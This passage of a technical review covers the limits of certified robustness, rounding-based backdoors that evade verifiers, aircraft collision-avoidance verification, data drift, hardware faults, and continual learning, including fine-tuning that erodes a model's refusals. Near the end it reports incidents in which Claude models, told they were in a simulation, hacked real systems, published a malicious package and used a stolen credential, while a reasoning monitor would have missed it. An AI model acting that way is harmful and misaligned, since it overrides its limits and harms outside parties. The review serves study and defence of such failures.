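This is about a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Image files store whole levels, so an attacker could change about 11% of the numbers by one level each. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, more than three times the radius.

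Certified radii have grown, but they remain small. The largest network in *LipNeXt*, with two billion parameters, classified 57.0% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and had certificates for 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 had certificates for 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network, but it classified only 41.0% of clean photographs correctly. Even a change of size 1 alters each number in the image by less than one brightness level on average.

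A certificate in one norm gives only limited protection against an attacker who uses another, and Cullen and colleagues calculate how much. For this photograph, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees safety under the maximum norm only up to 0.0013. The standard attack budget of 4/255 is about 12 times larger. Conversely, a maximum-norm certificate for 4/255 rules out Euclidean attacks only up to a length of 0.016. The network may still be robust beyond these limits, but the certificate does not prove it.

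Many changes that leave an input's meaning intact are far larger than the changes these certificates cover. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels. Mangal and colleagues list physical attacks, such as eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. For text, a certificate that covers three replaced words in a hundred does not cover a paraphrase that replaces forty, or an email with an extra sentence of instructions. For models that accept both pictures and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies only against changes to the picture, so an attacker can still change the words.

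Mangal and colleagues accept that norms are a poor measure of meaning, but they doubt that anyone can define a better one that allows proof. A second network could judge whether two pictures show the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks. They regard robustness within a small norm as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a model that changes its answer after an invisible change is hardly fit for them. They add that the same methods can cover some larger changes. For example, a rotation depends only on its angle, so a verifier can bound the angle instead of the pixels. This works for changes that someone has described in advance, so it helps with rotations much more than with stickers or persuasive emails.

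### The model that actually runs

Verifiers analyse a network, but in a deployed system other software prepares its input. Image systems, for example, commonly rescale colour values. If this step divides every value by 0.25, it makes any change to the photograph four times larger, so a certified radius of 0.5 at the network's input covers changes of only up to 0.125 in the photograph.

Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of its operations, which varies with the software and the processor. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the standard files for exchanging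 networks do not contain enough detail to determine the rounded result, so a few researchers verify the program code instead.

Rounding can corrupt the certifier's own calculation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network with two tiny weights, for which an existing certifier computed a sensitivity of exactly zero. A sensitivity of zero would mean no change to the input could alter the answer, yet the answer flips when the input goes from positive to negative. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside certified radii that rounding had inflated. A certifier can avoid these errors by calculating with exact fractions, although this is slow for large networks.

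A certifier that calculates exactly can still issue a false certificate if the deployed network rounds. Murray credits *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) with first showing this, by searching for inputs almost exactly ε from the boundary between classes. Murray then tested three ordinary image classifiers, using a certifier formally proved correct, and found false certificates only at radii of around a millionth or less. At the radii researchers normally use, an attack on every certified test image found no counterexample.

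Murray got a different result by deliberately altering the networks' parameters so that they add a very large constant and later subtract it. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic some detail is lost to rounding. The handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. For the other two classifiers, the attack refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) and 370 certificates (7.9%).

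Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a network's behaviour can depend almost entirely on where it runs. They gave a digit classifier a few extra neurons that compute sums like the one above and switch on a backdoor if the result reveals a particular precision or order of addition. One of these networks classified 98.11% of images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another responded to the order of addition, and its accuracy changed with the software library, the processor and even the number of images it handled at once:

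| Software and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, all of which detected the backdoor in the network in the table. But all eight missed a backdoor that depended on numerical precision, and four missed a version of the backdoor based on the order of operations that was harder to detect. The verifiers had correctly bounded the output in exact arithmetic, which the researchers call theoretical soundness. Practical soundness would require bounds on every output the deployed program might produce, and the researchers know of no verifier that achieves this when the order of operations varies unpredictably.

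In both studies, someone had to build the flaw into the network. The danger is therefore greatest for a company that verifies a model from a supplier it does not trust. Murray's results for unaltered networks suggest the danger is small for a company that trains its own. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect one could work if the deployed system always performed its operations in the same known order.

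Murray's own certifier subtracts a proven limit on the effect of rounding from the margin. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and took only milliseconds per image. The share of images both certified and correctly classified fell from 95.40% to 95.31% for the digit classifier and from 35.95% to 27.52% for CIFAR-10. With 16-bit numbers, which save memory and time, the method certified nothing. It also assumes standard rounding, which some specialised hardware does not use.

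### Do certificates provide security?

Cullen and colleagues conclude from such gaps that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Their first premise is that clean inputs and successful attacks can both have certificates. Adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

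A run-time check can protect against tampering if the deployer can justify a limit on the attacker's changes and accepts only inputs certified to at least that limit. The difficulty is justifying the limit. Physics may limit interference with a sensor, but nothing comparable restricts what someone can write in an email.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help an attacker. A certified radius marks out a region with no adversarial examples, so the attacker can skip it and search further away. They therefore want only trusted users to see the radii. Hiding the radii makes sense when an outsider has no other access to the model, but an attacker who has the parameters can usually compute the radius anyway. Knowing the radius also doesn't help an attacker who has to stay within the certified region, because that region contains no adversarial examples.

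The small radii and mismatched norms are probably the hardest objection to answer. A certificate covers only one kind of change to the input, up to a certain size. Mangal and colleagues reply that this is still progress, because no future attack within those limits can overturn the guarantee. They also argue that certification need not reduce accuracy in principle. If the classes are well separated, some function exists that is accurate, robust and easy to certify, though learning it may take a larger network. In *LipNeXt*, accuracy and certified accuracy both rose with network size, which gives this some support, but on ImageNet they still differed by almost 16 points at the smaller radius.

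Finally, Cullen and colleagues argue that deployers who trust a certificate may neglect other protections. They consider the objection that any improvement helps, and answer that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. They also consider the objection that today's users are specialists who know the limits, and reply that less technical managers will rely on the results too. This is plausible, but they give no example of a company that dropped other protections because of a certificate, and Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that few practitioners used certified defences. The argument is therefore stronger as a reason to describe certificates accurately than as evidence that they have done harm.

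### Aircraft collision avoidance

A correct certificate rules out every error within its stated set, which no amount of testing can do. After a million random tests without an error, the error rate could still be about three in a million. The guarantee is most useful when the set covers the conditions the system will actually meet and someone has specified the right answers in advance.

Collision avoidance for aircraft comes close to this ideal. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. Its engineers worked out the best advice beforehand and stored it in a table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the table takes up over 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, while a proposed replacement made of 45 neural networks takes up about 3 MB. Each network has only 300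 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

With so few inputs, a verifier can examine whole regions of the operating range instead of tiny neighbourhoods around test cases. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions, 125 of which exclude every kind of wrong advice. Engineers can also state requirements that make sense to a pilot, for example that the system must order a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that after ordinary training, only 9 of the 45 networks met all the requirements that applied to them. It also describes self-correcting versions of all 45 that provably meet them.

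Good advice at each moment does not guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart, because the advice changes as they move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether the networks' advice could lead there from a safe distance. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. Even under these conditions, they found encounters in which the early prototype let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they proved that a version with inputs rounded to a grid was safe.

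Results for simplified open-source systems have been mixed. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs of safety over whole encounters for one system that advises turns and another that advises climbs and descents. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), which seeks proofs with no time limit, found unsafe advice in a network that advises climbs and descents. After telling the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network advised a descent at the same rate. The two results may not conflict, since such proofs depend on their assumptions about the aircraft and the pilot.

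Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, take a more direct approach for the same kind of simplified system. They run the network on every point of a grid that covers the operating range and store the correct advice for each point where the network is wrong. In flight, the system looks in this small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks were right at 97% or more of the points, so the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the full table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

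The combined system matches the full table at every grid point. Because the check runs the network instead of analysing it, the result also accounts for rounding, provided the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic in the same way. The match does not show that the table's advice is safe. Aircraft will also usually be between grid points, where the check alone proves nothing. An earlier version used a verifier to cover the space between the points, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft already at the same altitude.

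## Faults and unexpected inputs when nobody is attacking

The proofs about aircraft encounters assumed perfect sensors. Real sensors fail, chips miscalculate, and the world changes, even when nobody intends harm. An attacker searches for the worst input, but these failures follow a probability distribution, so a developer can learn about them by sampling. If a system makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from those it receives in use, its error rate is probably between 1% and 3%. This estimate holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution, which changes over time.

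### Two kinds of change

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in which answers are correct. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each correct answer given the input. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. The hospital's new X-ray machine is an example because its images look different, but what counts as a broken bone has not changed.

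In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, if a new medical guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130, a patient with a reading of 135 now counts as ill, although the same reading counted as healthy before.

An operator can detect a change in the inputs by comparing new inputs with old ones. This does not work when a new medical guideline changes the correct answer for the same inputs, because patients' readings look the same before and after. To detect that change, the operator needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and these may arrive months later or never.

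### How much accuracy falls over time

Holzinger and Colletti measured how time affects classifier accuracy, using 37,921 yearbook portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. They trained classifiers to predict each student's recorded sex from all the photographs up to a certain year, then tested them on later ones. The best convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns in an image, correctly classified about 92.8% of new photographs from the last period in their training data. Their average accuracy on later periods was about 79%. A simple network that ignored the layout of the image started at 69.3% and lost only 7.1 points.

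The model with the best test score lost the most accuracy here, and Holzinger and Colletti conclude that such models are often the least robust after release. Even after this loss, the model's accuracy was 79%, well above the simple network's. Its advantage disappeared only in the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing. The size of the loss also depends on the task. When the models sorted scientific abstracts by subject, most lost only about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

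### Missing data and faulty chips

A data fault can be as simple as an empty field. AESIA describes an employee promotion system that collects records from several sources, any of which may leave some out. Employees with incomplete records could get unfairly low scores. The system alerts staff to every employee with less information on record than average, and produces a second ranking that fills the gaps with estimates based on employees whose records are complete.

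The harm depends on which data go missing. Suppose 100 of the linear classifier's 1,000 features drop to zero at random. The example input, which normally scores 2, still gets the answer "yes" about 96% of the time. But if a broken cable cuts off only features that favour "yes", losing 21 of them lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the answer.

Chips can also give wrong results without any error signal, a problem called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports a rate of about one fault per thousand devices in *How Meta Keeps Its AI Hardware Reliable*. The historical rate for random bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, was about one per million. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have about 20 silent faults.

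These faults are hard to find. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective graphics processors from a large cluster that trained language models. In the team's experience, standard tests miss over 60% of defective devices, because many chips fail only on particular data. Some faults appeared as the chips aged, and error-correcting memory did not catch them. The team now looks for faulty chips by repeating the exact computation that went wrong.

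A bit flip in a stored parameter lasts until someone reloads the model. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat and Saif, 2025) lists worn hardware, cosmic radiation and deliberate attacks among the causes. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. If the linear classifier stores each weight of 0.1 in a common 16-bit format, flipping one weight's sign bit changes the example's score by only 0.2. Flipping the most significant exponent bit turns 0.1 into about 6,550. The other 999 weights add up to at most 99.9, so that weight's feature determines every answer. If each feature agrees with the correct answer 51% of the time, the classifier's accuracy falls from about 74% to 51%. No other single flip in that weight would change the answer for the example input.

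In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit per run in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, either in a stored weight or in the result of a calculation, and tested the models on 13 tasks. Average accuracy across the three models fell by up to 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and by up to 5.01 points on tasks such as writing code. Flips in weights damaged long answers more than flips in calculations did, because a flipped weight affected every later step, whereas a flip in a calculation affected only one.

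These losses apply only to runs with a fault. If one run in a thousand had a fault, the average loss across all runs would be about 0.005 points. However, flipping a single bit may be too mild a test. In the simulated graphics processor faults reported in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), most corrupted numbers had more than one flipped bit.

Faults can also occur during training. *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that some of the resulting errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. A system that keeps learning after release remains exposed to this risk.

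### Software changes around an unchanged model

Users can get worse answers even when every model parameter is intact. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three software bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

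The third bug was in a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable word fragments return completely wrong results. It had been hidden by a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a different problem: parts of the software calculated with different precision and could lose the most probable fragment. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

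Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Many systems try to catch errors by checking the model's confidence. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and the system accepts the answer if the highest probability is above a threshold. Otherwise it can pass the input to a person.

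This fails when the model is confidently wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. Its probabilities indicate which of the two an image resembles more, so it may confidently label a photograph of an aeroplane "dog" if the image has a feature that separates dogs from cats.

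The linear classifier has the same weakness. Suppose 600 of its weights are positive and 400 negative, and a broken sensor reports +1 for every feature. The score is 0.1 × (600 − 400) = 20, ten times the score of the example input. This answer would pass a confidence threshold, although a simple rule that rejects inputs with 1,000 identical values would catch the fault.

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, methods based on confidence also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Checking whether several models disagree does not solve the problem, because models trained on the same classes can all make the same mistake. Adding an "anything else" class helped only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that arrived later.

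*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers a partial remedy. One network in the study describes each image with 768 numbers, but its confidence score is a single number that misses most small changes in that description. The paper's method, CANARY, also checks whether the description is typical of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. In 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, CANARY separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone. The improvement was often small, and it was largest for models whose confidence scores were already poor.

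Detecting errors is also a different goal from detecting unfamiliar inputs. A hospital wants its classifier to read images from the new X-ray machine correctly, so a system that rejected them all as unfamiliar would be of little use.

### Redundancy, fallback and shutdown

Detection misses some errors, so a deployed system also needs ways to limit their effects. Article 15 of the AI Act lists backups and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a high-risk system robust. AESIA gives the example of a police system that looks for false crime reports and runs in several data centres, so that a failure in one does not stop the service.

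Running the same model in several data centres protects against a power cut at one of them, but not against a wrong answer from the model. Running a calculation on two chips and comparing the results can reveal a faulty chip, but both chips will reproduce a mistake that the model learned in training. Suppose three models each make an error 5% of the time and the system takes a majority vote on a yes-or-no question. The vote is wrong only about 0.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if all three are copies of one model.

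Using several different models gives less protection against errors than it would if the models erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

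*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. These shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because weaker models also lower the accuracy of a vote in which every model counts equally.

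The same problem arises when separate organisations rely on similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections were presumably correct, but when models are similar, an applicant whom one wrongly rejects is more likely to be rejected by the others too.

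A fallback is most useful when it works differently from the model, as a person or a fixed rule does. AESIA recommends that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness is in doubt, and shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. Shutting down is safe only if something else can take over. For example, police officers must still be able to accept and assess reports when the AI system is off.

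### A simulation connected to the internet

The people who set up a system can also be wrong about its surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.

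In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents, which the company then considered closer to operational failures. The September assessment withdrew that judgement. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete their task. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence clearer, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented the incidents, but the misconfiguration does not fully explain the models' behaviour.

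The case also shows that a monitor can repeat the error it is meant to catch. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

### Why operators update their models

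Engineers can repair a broken sensor or correct a configuration, but even a model without faults becomes outdated. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software tool for tracking changes in medical data, warns that this decline can go unnoticed until someone reviews the model. It recommends regular retraining and monitoring that triggers maintenance before the model becomes unsafe.

Retraining can recover accuracy lost when the relationship between features and correct answers changes. Suppose the linear classifier starts with its usual accuracy of about 74%, with each feature agreeing with the correct answer 51% of the time. If 200 of the features then begin to agree only 49% of the time, accuracy falls to about 65%, although each feature is still +1 as often as before. Retraining on enough recent examples would reverse the signs of those 200 weights and bring accuracy back to 74%.

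Real losses may be partly recoverable in the same way. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) notes that accuracy can drop on newer data either because the data have become harder or because the model has not yet adapted to them. Its results suggest that the model often just needs to adapt. In AESIA's police example, officers record the true outcome when the system misjudges a report, and developers remove personal details from these cases and add them to later training data.

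A model that testers approved can lose accuracy even if its operator never updates it. The yearbook networks lost almost 14 points although their parameters did not change. Operators therefore update their models, even though each update can alter behaviour that testers have already checked.

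## How continued learning changes behaviour that was already tested

Deployed systems go on learning in several ways. They differ in what changes and in when a developer can test the result.

| Form | What changes | When a developer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The parameters, in a new version trained on old and recent data | Before each release |
| Fine-tuning | The parameters, through further training on a smaller data set for a particular purpose | Before release |
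| Online updates | The parameters, in frequent steps as data arrive | In the short time between updates, if at all |
| Adaptation during use | The parameters, while the model works on an input | Only by trying the procedure on other inputs beforehand |
| Stored memory | The inputs, because the system adds saved notes or records to them | Only by guessing what the memory will contain |

Learning from user reactions can take any of the first three forms, because it concerns where the data come from.

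Stored memory can change behaviour as much as training can. Suppose saved notes supply some of the linear classifier's 1,000 features. If new notes reverse 11 features that favoured "yes", the example input's score falls from 2 to −0.2 and the answer becomes "no", even though no weight has changed.

### Which forms are in use

The best-known chatbots do not change their parameters during a conversation. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, companies update them in separate phases, for example by collecting feedback, then training, testing and releasing a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

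In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would restrict self-service fine-tuning. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, according to a company email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Amazon, by contrast, offers Nova Forge, a service that lets companies build private variants of its models, as S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) reports.

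Some products update much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests code as people type, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. The software company MVTec offers a continual-learning feature for factory vision systems whose production environment changes, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026).

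Updating a model's parameters during use is still mostly at the research stage. S&P Global (2026) points out that what people call learning in a conversation is usually the model responding to the text it has been given. Nvidia has published a method that updates the parameters as the model processes a long input.

Memory is already common in agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes updates to memory, search indexes and the model itself in an agent's "learn" stage. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes leading models as increasingly dependent on memory and other stored state that their providers control.

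### One training step in the linear classifier

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. McCloskey and Cohen first reported it in 1989, according to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026). A model uses the same parameters for many inputs, so a change that corrects one answer also affects others.

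Suppose the example input x, with its score of 2, is correctly a "yes". The developer now trains the classifier on a new case z, which also scores 2 but should get "no". The two inputs agree in 750 features and differ in 250. Multiplying them feature by feature and adding up the results therefore gives 750 − 250 = 500. If the loss for a "no" case is simply its score, the gradient with respect to the weights is z, and a step with a rate of 0.001 gives:

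w(new) = w(old) − 0.001 × z
new score of z = 2 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 1
new score of x = 2 − 0.001 × 500 = 1.5

The step correctly lowers the score of z, but it also reduces the margin of x by a quarter. The absolute weights still add up to almost exactly 100, so the certified radius of x falls from 0.02 to about 0.015. An attack that changes every feature by 0.018 could not succeed before the update, but now it lowers the score of x from 1.5 to −0.3. Four such steps bring the score of x to zero.

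If every weight instead moved up or down by 0.001 at random, the score of x would typically change by only 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03.

The training step does more damage because the gradients for x and z conflict. For a small step, the loss on an old example changes by approximately

−λ × (old gradient · new gradient)

where λ is the step size and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If this product is negative, learning the new example raises the loss on the old one. Similar inputs do not always conflict. If z had been a "yes" case, the same overlap would have raised the score of x to 2.5.

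### Why deep networks forget more

The calculation above leaves out much of what happens in a deep network. After thorough training on an old task, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no forgetting. Forgetting then depends on curvature, or how steeply the old loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on one task and then on another. Nearly 10% of the second task's update, measured by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions where the first task's loss rose fastest. A random update would put about 0.06% there, so the real update was roughly 160 times more concentrated in those directions. Random updates of the same size caused negligible forgetting.

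Training a model on a new task can change it in directions to which an old task is sensitive. Peng and colleagues compare this to an unintended adversarial attack on the old task. It happened even when the old task was to classify photographs and the new one was to judge the sentiment of a text. They attribute this to training, which leaves layers that respond strongly in only a few directions. These layers shape both the old task's sensitive directions and the new task's gradients, which brings the two into closer alignment. They derived this explanation for simplified networks without non-linear components, so it is less certain for the networks companies use.

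A deep network may forget an old task that seems unrelated to the new one, whereas a single-layer model such as the linear classifier forgets x only because x and z overlap.

### Ways to protect old behaviour

Regularisation adds a penalty for changing what the model has learned. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a well-known version, adds this to the new loss:

(c/2) × sum of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ(old))²

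Here Fᵢ measures how sensitive the old task is to parameter i, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The choice of c is a trade-off between stability and plasticity, because the model learns little if c is too large and forgets if it is too small.

In the linear classifier, all features are +1 or −1, so every weight is equally important, and the penalty shortens the step without changing its direction. The score of z still falls twice as far as that of x. Reducing z's score from 2 to zero therefore lowers x's score by one point and halves its certified radius, however strong the penalty is.

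Replay keeps some old examples and trains on them along with the new ones. A related method, A-GEM, uses stored examples to remove the part of each step that would harm performance on them. For the linear classifier, that means moving the weights along z − 0.5x instead of z. The score of x then stays at 2, while the score of z falls by 0.75 per step instead of 1. The developer gives up some speed and has to store old data, which may be private. Training can also still harm performance on old inputs outside the store. For example, if an old "yes" case overlaps with z by 500 but not at all with x, its score would still fall by 0.5 per step.

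A third approach gives each task separate parameters and leaves the old ones unchanged. This can prevent forgetting almost completely, but the model grows with each task and reuses less of what it learned from one task on another. The system also has to select the right parameters for each input. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System* describes such methods as hard to use in systems that must respond very quickly.

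### Upgrades that improve the average

An update can raise accuracy and still introduce many errors. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 cases rises from 90% to 92%. The new version may have fixed 200 errors and made no new ones, or fixed 700 and made 500 new ones. In the second case, the system is now worse for anyone who relied on the 500 answers that used to be correct.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for learning from conversations that improved a model unevenly when measured. The method uses the user's next message as a hint about what was wrong with the model's answer. It calculates how likely the model was to write each word fragment of the answer, then repeats the calculation with the next message included. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less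 likely in the second calculation, and training then makes the model less likely to write them in future. An unrelated next message barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

In one study, researchers trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations. One of them, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on a general test of helpfulness and from 81.9 to 83.2 on following instructions, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests when trained on conversations that contained useful feedback. When trained on randomly chosen conversations, it improved on three but fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the difficult prompts. Drops this small may be partly due to chance, and because all these scores are averages, they do not measure how many individual answers became worse.

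The same work shows that a model can sometimes learn without forgetting. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B three preferences in turn, with 500 simulated user interactions for each, and the earlier preferences remained strong. In this case, it seems too strong to say, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* does, that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the tiny networks of 35 years ago. However, the three preferences were compatible, which made them easier to learn together.

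### Robustness after a sequence of tasks

A model can keep its accuracy on old tasks and still be easy to attack. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) compares methods trained on sequences of tasks. In one sequence the tasks are handwritten digits rotated by different angles, and in another they are groups of classes from CIFAR-100. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one.

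| Method | Digits, clean | Digits, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.3% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 10.3% |
| EWC | 80.7% | 45.1% | 56.8% | 12.6% |
| GEM | 96.7% | 11.9% | 60.6% | 21.2% |
| DGP | 98.1% | 81.6% | 67.2% | 36.6% |
| SHIELD, best version | 98.3% | 82.9% | 67.5% | 63.1% |

GEM, the method from which A-GEM derives, lost only about one point of accuracy on clean images from earlier digit tasks as it learned later ones. A developer who checked only clean images would conclude that it had hardly forgotten anything. Under AutoAttack, however, it did worse than ordinary training. Its accuracy under projected gradient descent was 76.5%, so a developer who tested with that attack alone would also have missed the weakness.

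SHIELD uses a second network to generate separate parameters for each task and trains them with interval bounds. In these tests, the system receives a label identifying the task each image belongs to, but a deployed system may not have that label.

These figures do not show how much robustness each model lost, because they give only the final result, and methods such as GEM and EWC were never designed to resist attacks. *BIRD* (2025) offers more direct evidence, noting that robust image models often lose their robustness when developers fine-tune them on new data. Models can also forget defences against particular attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) calls this an important problem when a model trains against one new attack after another. KataGo, however, continued to beat its earlier adversaries through nine rounds of retraining.

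Protecting robustness does not always reduce accuracy. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) adds three components to existing training methods and finds that in most cases they improve robustness while accuracy on ordinary inputs stays competitive or rises.

### Harmless fine-tuning and lost refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later training can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave the open model LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems. Afterwards it gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests from three standard collections. The rate was 46.4% after fine-tuning on computer code but only 6.2% after fine-tuning on film reviews, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

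Alssum and colleagues treated this as catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the earlier task that the model forgets, and tested the usual methods for preventing it. In the table, lower is better for unsafe answers and higher is better for problems solved.

| Method | Unsafe answers after maths training | Maths problems solved | Unsafe answers after code training | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
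| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Model merging | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

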